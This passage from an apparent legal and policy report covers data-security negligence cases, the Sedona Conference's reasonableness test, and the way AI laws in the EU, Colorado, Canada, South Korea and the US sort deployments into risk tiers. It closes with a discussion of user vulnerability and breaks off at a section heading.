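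The FTC was less successful against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. Someone had installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy, which exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people to anyone on LimeWire's network. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme with safeguards "appropriate to respondent's size and complexity", almost the same wording as the Safeguards Rule.

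In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, but held that an order to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" was unenforceable. They imagined a later hearing at which the FTC's expert says a reasonable programme must include some safeguard x, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD disagrees. The judge could not tell from the order who was right. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was managing the company. An order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been specific enough.

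TeachPrivacy, a privacy-law blog, observes that the court seemingly avoided a conflict with *Wyndham* by not deciding whether weak security is unfair. The decisions are compatible if a general standard is clear enough for a law but too vague for an order that carries penalties against one firm. Boshell warned in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the ruling cast doubt on the FTC's existing orders, which were risk-based and relied on evolving industry standards. The FTC has since written more detailed orders. Its 2025 order against the web-hosting company GoDaddy still requires a general security programme, but it also names particular measures, such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. A regulator that wanted to correct a companion app would probably have to be just as specific, for example by stating how soon a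 trained person must review a message that mentions suicide.

A bank can also have the right security software and use it badly. Patco, a small construction company in Maine, used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll. In May 2009, thieves who had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions took $588,851 from its account in six withdrawals. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407 of this. The bank's software gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214, and the first fraudulent one scored 790, but nobody at the bank was reading the scores.

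A high score triggered the security questions, but so did any payment over $1, because the bank had lowered the threshold from $100,000. Patco's staff therefore had to type the answers for every payment, which gave keyloggers, programs that secretly record keystrokes, many more chances to capture the answers. The parties disputed whether a keylogger had caused this theft.

American commercial law makes a bank bear the loss from an unauthorised transfer unless its security procedure was commercially reasonable for the particular customer. In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit held that the bank's procedure was not. The court criticised the bank's "one-size-fits-all" threshold, which ignored Patco's regular and predictable habits, and relied on the bank's failures taken together rather than on any single one. It left open whether Patco had duties of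 its own. According to Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012), the bank lost even though its authentication technology fully complied with federal guidance.

Companies still often fail to act promptly on security alerts. In October 2025, Britain's data-protection regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a breach that affected 6.6 million people. Capita's system had raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. An AI deployer could make a similar mistake by buying software that flags users in crisis and assigning nobody to read the flags.

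### Who owes the duty, and who has to prove it

Patco could rely on a statute that allocates losses between banks and customers. Most victims of data theft have no such statute, and to win a negligence claim they must first show that the firm owed them a duty of care. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group sued after thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former staff and used some of it to file false tax returns. UPMC had required its employees to supply the data. The employees alleged that UPMC stored it on an internet-connected system without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication.

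The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived it. The court held that a company that collects and stores data in this way creates a risk and must take reasonable care to limit it. The thieves' crime did not excuse UPMC, because theft was the danger that poor security created. Courts in other states have disagreed. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) cites an Illinois appeal court that found no duty to safeguard personal information, and a Georgia Supreme Court decision that appears to reject one.

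The GDPR explicitly requires appropriate security, so European litigation has concentrated on proof. In 2019, hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data about more than six million people. One woman sued the agency for about €500 because she feared that someone would misuse her data. In Case C-340/21 (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate. National courts must examine the actual measures and risks. But the agency has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it can't avoid paying compensation merely because criminals caused the damage. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

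The burden of proof matters a great deal because outsiders seldom have the figures needed to estimate what an extra safeguard would have achieved, as Carfora and Orlando's data on breaches illustrate. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the Bulgarian agency loses, whereas in an American negligence case the victim loses. This difference may affect more cases than the choice between the Hand formula and a rule of gross disproportion.

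### The Sedona Conference's incremental test

Since the American decisions left "reasonable" largely undefined, a working group of the Sedona Conference, a non-profit legal institute, proposed a definition in 2021. It is a proposal and binds no court. Under it, a firm's security is unreasonable if

B2 − B1 < (P × H)1 − (P × H)2

Here B is the burden of the safeguards, P is the probability of harm and H is its size. The number 1 marks the security the firm had, and 2 marks the security the claimant thinks it should have had. The left side is the extra burden, and the right side is the reduction in expected harm. Both sides include effects on the firm, the claimant and everyone else.

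The Sedona test corrects a weakness in a literal reading of Hand's formula. Suppose a firm's expected harm is $1 million, and a $600,000 safeguard would reduce it by 40%, or $400,000. Under the Sedona test, the firm can reasonably do without the safeguard, because it costs more than it would save. A literal reading of Hand's formula would seem to make the firm negligent, because it compares the $600,000 with the full $1 million.

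The test gives the same answer as the economists' analysis for the companion app in the discussion of optimal spending. Stopping at $216,000 is unreasonable, because raising spending to $532,000 would save the firm and its users together about twice what the increase costs. A further increase to $800,000 would cost $268,000 and save them only about $188,000, so the firm need not make it.

The Sedona Conference illustrates the test with an invented start-up that has 22 employees, no revenue and the mortgage records of about 20 million borrowers. A security scan finds a flaw in its main product. The company postpones the repair until a scheduled overhaul months later, and in the meantime a hacker steals and publishes the records. An expert estimates that an immediate repair would have lowered the chance of a harmful breach in that period from 12.2% to 1.7%. The repair would therefore have reduced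 the expected harm by 10.5% of the $740,000 at stake, or $77,700.

The repair would have cost an extra $5,000. The start-up shows that it also had a 59% chance of putting the service out of action for two days, and clients would have lost $35,000 of value a day. Adding this expected loss of $41,300 brings the burden to $46,300. The benefit is larger, so the delay was unreasonable.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of harm. The $740,000 estimate is less than four cents per borrower. If it had been below about $441,000, the same delay would have been reasonable, and at one dollar per borrower the benefit of the repair would have been $2.1 million. The working group counts only harm for which local law gives a remedy, and American courts disagree about whether distress or loss of privacy qualifies. If thieves publish what people told a companion app, most of the damage may be distress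 and loss of privacy, so the app's security could be reasonable in one state and unreasonable in another.

In another of the group's examples, a medical-testing company with 500 employees leaves one computer poorly protected because its largest client's billing software won't run otherwise, and hackers get in through it. Securing the machine would have cost $1,000, plus $1.8 million a year in lost profit from that client. Both sides agree that such a breach would cause patients $10 million of harm, but they disagree about how far securing the machine would have lowered the yearly chance of one. The state attorneys general estimate 28.2 percentage points, which makes the protection worth $2.82 million. The company estimates 2.7 points, or $270,000. The company loses only if the true figure is above 18 points, so the outcome depends on which expert the judge believes. Hand later wrote of the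 "inherent uncertainties" in applying his formula.

Being poor doesn't excuse a firm under this test. If its service has little value and the danger is great, the firm may have to adopt safeguards that will put it out of business. But if the service is very useful, losing it counts as part of the burden, and a firm with few resources may be justified in carrying on without the safeguard. The companion app's owner, then, couldn't defend itself by showing that hiring three more staff to review crisis messages would ruin it. It would have to show that its users would lose more if the app closed than if it ran without the reviews. This seems to be the right question. A firm's size therefore affects its duty only through what other people would lose, which is a narrower role than the wording of the American rules suggests.

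Courts and regulators can use industry custom and statute as shortcuts for judging whether a firm's security is reasonable. If a firm lacks a safeguard that its industry customarily uses, its security counts as unreasonable unless it can justify the omission. Following the custom helps a firm less because, as Judge Learned Hand wrote in the T.J. Hooper tugboat case, a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new precautions. If a firm breaks a rule that requires a specific safeguard, its security is presumed unreasonable, though where the law allows, the firm can rebut that presumption with a cost-benefit argument. Often neither shortcut will be available for judging AI deployers, because many of their products are too new for settled customs.

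### Flexible standards and fixed lists

The usual complaint about the reasonableness standard is that a firm learns what was reasonable only after it has been sued. The medical-testing company could have done the calculation honestly in advance and still lost. Official guidance helps only partly, since it isn't binding and a firm that follows it may still be liable, as Patco's bank discovered. In *Locking Down Reasonable Cybersecurity Duty*, Tschider proposes making liability more predictable by basing the duty on the risk of each situation. Firms would then know which facts matter, but they would still have to estimate the probabilities.

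The Center for Democracy & Technology (2017), a digital-rights group, defended the FTC's approach during the LabMD litigation, arguing that more than sixty enforcement actions had established a baseline for data security. The Third Circuit thought that the FTC's complaints could alert firms with similar practices, but agreed with Wyndham that settlements in which nobody admits liability were "of little use" for learning the specific requirements. It gave more weight to a 2007 FTC guidebook that warned against many of the practices at issue.

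The stronger argument for flexible standards is that lists go out of date. Ocean Bank, Patco's bank, chose its system to satisfy guidance from 2005. By 2009, keyloggers were a persistent problem across the industry, and many banks had moved to devices that generate a new password each time. The Sedona working group expects the "half-life" of what counts as reasonable protection to be brief.

Lists of required security measures are also slow to change. In late 2024, the US health department proposed replacing much of the flexibility in the HIPAA Security Rule with specific requirements. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* lists multifactor authentication, wider encryption, network mapping and vulnerability testing among them. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments and describes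 it as the first major update in more than ten years to a 23-year-old rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved its target for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027 and now classes the proposal among its "long term actions". The existing rule remains enforceable in the meantime.

The proposal is also evidence against relying on flexibility alone. The existing rule lets a provider replace certain safeguards, including encryption, with an alternative if it documents why they aren't reasonable in its case. The department wants to remove most of this choice, partly because some providers had treated such safeguards as optional. Some items on a list also stay relevant for years, such as avoiding default passwords, which were already a bad idea in 2008.

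Regulators can require a short list of durable precautions and leave the rest to judgement. New York's financial regulator did roughly this. It warned against "overly prescriptive" standards in its 2017 security regulation, but since November 2025 it has required most of the firms it supervises to use multifactor authentication for anyone who enters their systems. A list for AI deployers would have to be shorter, because a provider can replace the underlying model within months. Requirements to keep logs and assign a named person to read alerts would probably still make sense after a change of model, but a required wording for the chatbot's instructions probably wouldn't.

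Texas has used lists to give small firms more certainty. Under a 2025 law, a business with fewer than 250 employees is safe from punitive damages after a breach if it had followed a security programme suited to its size. Firms with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures such as password rules and staff training. Those with 20 to 99 must follow a basic set of published controls, and those with 100 to 249 must follow a full security framework. Victims can still sue for their actual losses. The tiers depend on the number of employees and ignore the data a firm holds, so the Sedona Conference's start-up, with 22 employees and 20 million mortgage records, would need only the basic set.

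## How AI laws sort deployments into risk tiers

Most AI laws sort uses of AI into risk tiers, each with its own duties, whereas Texas sorts firms by headcount. A deployer looks up the duties for its tier, so it doesn't have to estimate probabilities as the Sedona Conference's test requires. Legislators have already made a rough estimate for each class of uses, but deployments in the same class can differ greatly in expected harm.

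### The European Union's four tiers

The AI Act bans the practices in its top tier. These include certain kinds of social scoring, exploiting people's age or disability in ways that cause significant harm and, since 2 December 2026, making fake intimate images of real people. The second tier contains high-risk systems, which firms may sell and use if they meet a long list of requirements. The third imposes transparency duties on systems and content such as chatbots and deepfakes. A system can belong to both of these middle tiers.

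Everything else may operate with almost no restrictions. Providers and deployers in every tier must support their staff's AI literacy, but since the European Union weakened that rule in July 2026, they no longer have to guarantee any particular level.

The triage assistant in Deployment C is high-risk because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage. The companion app in Deployment B talks to lonely teenagers at night, but it is in the same transparency tier as the returns assistant in Deployment A, which handles refunds.

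### How a use becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* gives two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, if an outside body must check that product. Many medical devices fall into this group. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The tier depends on the purpose, so the same language model is high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it corrects the spelling in a job advert.

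A system on the Annex III list can avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing applications by date, or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of their lives such as their finances or performance at work. Most tools that score applicants or borrowers profile people, so they don't qualify.

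The provider decides whether the exception applies, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed in 2025 to abolish this registration, but the Parliament and the member states kept a simplified version. That was sensible, because without registration regulators would have no easy way to find the firms that had exempted themselves.

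The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not bind the courts.

Under the draft, a human reviewer doesn't change a system's tier. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which a deployer uses it, and that high-risk systems already require oversight. The triage assistant in Deployment C therefore stays in the same tier, although the nurse makes it safer.

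General-purpose assistants are harder to assign to a risk tier because one product has so many uses. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines the purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and that a user who chooses a high-risk purpose may take on a provider's obligations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give more weight to what the provider tells its customers. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude those uses if the advertising promotes them.

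This could make a large difference to an employer that ranks job applicants with a general chatbot. Ranking applicants this way would normally make the employer a provider. But if the vendor's marketing has already made the system high-risk, the employer hasn't changed its purpose and would seem to remain a deployer, with much lighter duties.

### What EU deployers must do

Article 26 requires deployers to inform others about a high-risk system as well as to oversee, monitor and log it. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing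 from the EU database.

The European Commission's text of the article lets deployers organise their own resources for human oversight and sets no number of reviewers or maximum error rate. A hospital may comply whether it assigns one trained nurse or five nurses to check 50 suggestions an hour, though five will probably catch more mistakes.

Public bodies and some private deployers, such as credit scorers, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, the people at risk, the likely harms, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints. They must send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and update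 the assessment when the facts change. They may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, and since July 2026 they may refer to one they have already written under data-protection law.

An ordinary private employer doesn't have to write the Article 27 assessment, even though hiring is on the high-risk list. Article 27 also doesn't require deployers to abandon a system after a bad assessment. They must describe the dangers in writing and report them to a regulator, and the embarrassment may push them to act.

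The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must design chatbots so that people learn from the start that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must tell people about any use of systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by their biometric data. They must also label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Such text is exempt if somebody with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, but a spelling check doesn't count. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

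The firm behind the companion app is probably a provider, so it has to build in a notice telling users that they are dealing with an AI. The notice costs the firm very little, but it probably does little to protect users, because somebody who has spent months confiding in an artificial companion usually knows that it is one.

### The 2026 timetable and the systems it misses

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The amending regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moves the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in products covered by Annex I. The new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the deployer duties in Articles 26 and 27.

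| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, and the rule on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on fake intimate images and AI-generated child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III |
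| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union says it delayed the rules because the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Starting on time would have meant fining firms for not meeting standards that were still unfinished.

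The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a system was on the market before the starting date, the Act applies to its providers and deployers only once its design changes significantly. Under the amended text, the relevant date is when that type and model first went on sale. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could remain outside the high-risk rules in 2030, even for employers who bought it that year, provided that the vendor had not changed its design significantly. AI products change so often that many will lose this exemption quickly. But it gives vendors a reason to postpone significant changes, including some that would make the product safer.

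### How much risk may remain

A high-risk system can meet every requirement of the EU AI Act and still hurt people. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes that judgment or how much harm is acceptable.

The Commission's original proposal would have required firms to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2023 the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable if read strictly. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which allowed for reasonableness and for weighing costs against benefits. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and the people affected to have a say, because deciding whether a risk is acceptable is partly a moral judgement.

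The final text doesn't mention reasonableness or cost at this point. Read literally, it requires a provider to make a $5 million design change that prevents one minor injury a decade, if the change is technically feasible. Under the British ALARP principle, the provider would not have to make the change because the cost is grossly disproportionate. European regulators will probably not insist on the literal reading, but "acceptable" sets no numerical target for a cautious firm, although the delayed standards may set one.

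The provider also makes this judgement before it knows who a deployer's users are. A risk that is acceptable in a system for screening experienced managers may be unacceptable when the applicants are 16-year-olds looking for their first job. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system that presents a risk to health, safety or rights, but not to repeat the provider's test for its own users.

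### How many systems are high-risk

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Two years later the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it couldn't classify the remaining 40% or so. The high-risk share of its sample was therefore between 18% and 58%.

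The institute used a non-random sample and had to work from drafts of the Act. The unclear cases were mostly in employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety. The 2026 amendments should settle some of the product cases, since AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Even so, specialists with ample time couldn't classify two in five of the systems. A shop with 60 employees would have to pay a lawyer for the same uncertain answer, leaving less money for safeguards.

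### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 Act also had a high-risk tier. It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Besides their duty of care, deployers had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment at least once a year and report any algorithmic discrimination they found to the state's attorney general. Courts would presume that a deployer that did what the Act required had taken reasonable care, so the listed duties gave firms a specific way to meet the negligence standard.

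The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no high-risk tier. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. A tool does so if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The 2024 Act required only that the output could have altered the outcome. The new law would therefore not cover a landlord who receives a score and proves that it made no difference, though the 2024 Act might have.

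For example, a landlord who uses software to score rental applicants must tell them so beforehand, though a prominent notice on the application page is enough. If the landlord rejects an applicant, he must give her a plain-language explanation of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. She can find out which kinds of personal data the landlord used and correct factual errors, such as an eviction that never happened, but she can't demand a correction of the score itself. She can also ask for a human review, which the landlord must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the original evidence rather than simply adopt the software's output. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, when the duties begin, to adopt detailed rules.

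Colorado's new law largely exempts healthcare. Hospitals and health insurers covered by HIPAA must give patients little more than a general notice that they use advanced technology, except when they decide on jobs or financial assistance. Medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration are also exempt. The triage assistant in Deployment C is therefore high-risk in Europe but almost untouched by Colorado's law, so Colorado must rely on other medical rules to regulate it.

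### Was the retreat justified?

Businesses objected mainly to the cost of the 2024 Act. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in Colorado. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, businesses criticised the breadth of the risk-management duties and the impact assessments. A deployer would have had to pay for much of this paperwork even if it was careful and its tool was harmless.

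Colorado also faced pressure from the federal government. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out the 2024 Act as "excessive State regulation" (Holland & Knight, 2026). x.AI, a large AI developer, challenged the Act in federal court in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on x.AI's side. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the lawsuit could still delay the replacement. The best argument for replacing the Act may be that a narrow law that takes effect protects more people than a broad one that a court suspends, although this has nothing to do with how well impact assessments work.

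The case against it is that the new rights help people only after a bad decision, and only if they ask. Suppose a letting company's screening tool wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 applicants a year. If one in ten of those rejected applicants requests a review and the reviewer corrects every mistake, 180 people still lose a home they should have had. Testing that halved the errors before the tool went into use would have spared 100 people without any of them having to ask. With these invented figures, reviews would help more people than testing only if more than half of those wrongly rejected requested one.

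Individual review is also bad at finding discrimination, because the reviewer sees only one file, and a rejection may look sensible on its own. The pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of files and finds that the tool rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income and rental history. Anti-discrimination law still applies to such a tool, and a developer or deployer can't use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. But a victim who sues needs evidence of the pattern, and the deployer no longer has to write the impact assessment, which would have been the most likely place to find it.

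Enforcement also looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, if he thinks it can be fixed. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee's time.

The 2024 Act never applied, so nobody knows whether its assessments would have exposed much discrimination or only produced documents. The right to an explanation and a review is worth having and works well for correcting mistakes about individuals, such as a false eviction record, but it is a poor substitute for testing a tool that makes thousands of decisions. The legislature could have kept one short duty, to compare error rates between groups, and dropped the rest of the paperwork.

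### Scoring impact, confirming it, or measuring the model

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts the federal government's automated decision systems into four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. A department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision answers a long questionnaire about the stakes, the data and whether the effects are reversible, and the score determines the system's level. Systems on the two lower levels may make decisions without direct human involvement. On the two upper levels, a person must make the final decision. The requirements for expert review and senior approval also rise with the level.

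Canadian departments can lower a system's impact level by adding safeguards. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the system's impact score falls by 15%. For example, a score of 54% of the maximum would fall to about 46%, which moves the system from the third level, which starts above 50%, to the second. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, safeguards do not change the tier. The Canadian method encourages departments to add safeguards, but it also gives officials an incentive to change their answers when a system scores just above a threshold, such as at 52%.

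South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as energy, healthcare, hiring and lending. A firm classifies its own system but can ask the science ministry to confirm the result. That option would have been useful for the 40% of systems that appliedAI couldn't classify. Firms that offer high-impact AI must manage its risks, provide human supervision, protect users and explain results as far as technically possible. These duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it, so an employer that only uses purchased software to screen applicants may count as a user and have no duties under the act. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

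Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, a federal agency's use of AI is high-impact when the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects somebody's rights or safety. The agency must test the system in advance, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who oversee it and offer people a way to appeal. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The same administration attacked Colorado's 2024 Act, and it doesn't require impact assessments of private businesses.

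Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, assign risk tiers to models rather than to uses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted similar policies. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards and better protection against theft. The developer does this work, and a deployer only has to follow the usage terms in its contract. These tiers mostly measure adversarial harm, the damage the worst user could do with the model, so a deployer can learn almost nothing from them about the harm its chatbot might do to an ordinary customer.

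| Scheme | What it classifies | Who classifies | When the classification changes | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems, by intended purpose | Provider, supervised by national authorities | Yearly review of the Annex III list | High-risk: oversight, monitoring, logs, notices; some must assess effects on rights |
| Colorado, 2024 (never applied) | Systems that are a substantial factor in consequential decisions | Developer and deployer | Yearly impact assessment, and after major changes | Reasonable care, risk management, impact assessment, notice, correction, appeal |
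| Colorado, from 2027 | Tools that materially influence consequential decisions | Developer and deployer; attorney general can clarify by rule | No fixed schedule | Notice, explanation, correction, human review, records |
| Canada, federal | Automated administrative decisions, on four levels | Department, by questionnaire | On a schedule, and when the system changes | Review, notice, explanation and human involvement that depend on the level |
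| South Korea | High-impact AI in listed areas | Firm; ministry confirms on request | Government can add areas by decree | If it offers AI services: risk management, explanation, supervision, user protection |
| US federal agencies | Uses where AI is the principal basis for a significant decision | Agency | Yearly inventory of uses | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, appeals |
| Frontier developers | Models, by dangerous capability | Developer | When tests show new abilities | Follow the developer's usage terms |

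### One chatbot under every scheme

Suppose a public agency covered by every scheme puts a chatbot on its website for people who need help paying rent. At first the chatbot only explains the rules. Later the agency has it ask applicants about their income and household, then send a caseworker a score for how likely each applicant is to qualify. The caseworker reads the application and decides.

The schemes treat the chatbot in roughly the same way as long as it only explains. In the EU, the provider must make sure that people know they are talking to AI. Colorado exempts the chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use. The Canadian directive and the American memorandum barely cover it because it doesn't decide anything. But it could still wrongly tell a family that they don't qualify, and if they never apply as a result,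 they have no adverse decision to appeal.

The frameworks no longer classify the chatbot the same way once it produces a score. Under the AI Act it becomes high-risk, because Annex III covers tools that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The agency can't avoid this by arguing that the score only prepares the caseworker's decision, because scoring somebody's finances is profiling. South Korea's law also lists decisions about eligibility for public services. In Canada, the chatbot's level would depend on the agency's answers to the questionnaire. Colorado's new law applies only if the score affects the outcome. The American memorandum presumes that some decisions about benefits are high-impact, but the agency could rebut this by showing that the caseworker relies mainly on the application. The score changes nothing under a frontier developer's policy, because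 the chatbot still uses the same model.

Most of this disagreement is about how much influence a machine must have before the strict duties apply. The American "principal basis" test sets the highest threshold, and the Canadian directive sets the lowest, since it covers tools that merely assist an official. A busy caseworker may approve whatever the score suggests, so having a caseworker in the process doesn't show that the machine has little influence. An agency could measure that influence by withholding the score from a random sample of files and comparing the decisions. If the approval rate for low-scoring applicants is 30% without the score and 5% with it, the chatbot's score is determining the outcome in many of those cases.

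The companion app in Deployment B is outside the strict tier of every scheme because it doesn't decide whether anyone gets a job, a loan or a benefit. Annex III doesn't list companionship, and the app's capability tier would be the same even if all its users were children. By contrast, a shop that uses bought-in software to rank 30 job applicants a year deploys a high-risk system.

The European Commission reviews the Annex III list every year and can add uses to it without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, none of which covers companionship. The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether the list needs new areas, and only the Parliament and the member states can add them.

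## How user vulnerability changes expected harm

The companion app in Deployment B stays in the same risk tier whether its users are contented adults or people in the middle of a breakdown, but its expected harm is much higher in the second case. User vulnerability is any trait or situation that makes harm to a user more likely, more severe, or both. Vulnerability matters even for the returns assistant in Deployment A. A $20 refund that arrives a week late is a nuisance to most customers, but a few may have needed the money for food.

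### Groups and situations

Lawmakers usually treat vulnerability as a trait of groups, such as children, the elderly and people with disabilities. Groups are convenient because they are easy to name in a statute and their membership changes slowly. But vulnerability can also depend on a person's situation. A man with a steady job and plenty of friends may be vulnerable for some months after his wife dies, but not before or afterwards. The bioethicist Florencia Luna argued in 2009 that vulnerability consists of layers, which people gain and lose as their circumstances change. The legal theorist Martha Fineman goes further and regards it as a permanent part of being human. Her view is a good reason to protect everybody, but it doesn't help a firm with three trained reviewers decide whose messages to read first.

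Group membership is often a poor guide to how vulnerable a person is. A retired engineer of 70 may understand a chatbot's limits better than her grandson. A person's situation is a better guide, but a firm can learn about it only by asking users or analysing what they write, and many users would object to that.

### What the law already asks of firms

In the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip because his employer had not shielded him properly. The tissue was already premalignant, the burn set off a cancer, and he died three years later. The employer had to pay for the death, although it could have foreseen only a burn. Under this principle, which American lawyers call the eggshell-skull rule, a wrongdoer is liable for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. The rule doesn't change what counts as careless. But a careless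 deployer must pay for what its most fragile users lose, so it can't base its estimate of expected harm on a typical user.

The standard of care rises when a firm knows that someone is especially vulnerable. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker with one good eye lost it when a chip of metal flew off a bolt. He was no more likely than his colleagues to have such an accident, but the House of Lords held that his employer, which knew about his eye, had to consider how much worse an accident would be for him. It should have given him goggles even if it didn't need to give them to everyone.

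A firm may also owe extra care to vulnerable people it has never met. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen guarded a trench in a pavement with a long-handled hammer. Sighted people could easily avoid the hammer, but a blind man tripped over it. About one person in 500 was blind, and the House of Lords held that the Board should have expected blind pedestrians and protected them too. A light fence would have been enough. The case suggests that a deployer can't defend itself just by showing that its vulnerable users are rare and unknown to it, at least if the precaution is cheap.

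EU consumer law normally judges a commercial practice by its effect on the average consumer. But some practices are likely to distort the decisions only of an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this effect, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. The Commission's 2021 guidance adds vulnerabilities that depend on context, so the directive is less tied to fixed groups than its wording suggests.

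The AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" if they materially distort somebody's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies to deployers as well as providers, even if nobody intended to distort behaviour. The Act gives extreme poverty as an example of such a social or economic situation, so the ban clearly covers an app that exploits extremely poor people by pushing loans on them. It is less clear that grief or loneliness qualifies. A chatbot that fails to notice a user is in crisis probably doesn't exploit anyone, so the ban leaves most ordinary failures to other rules.

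### How many users are in distress

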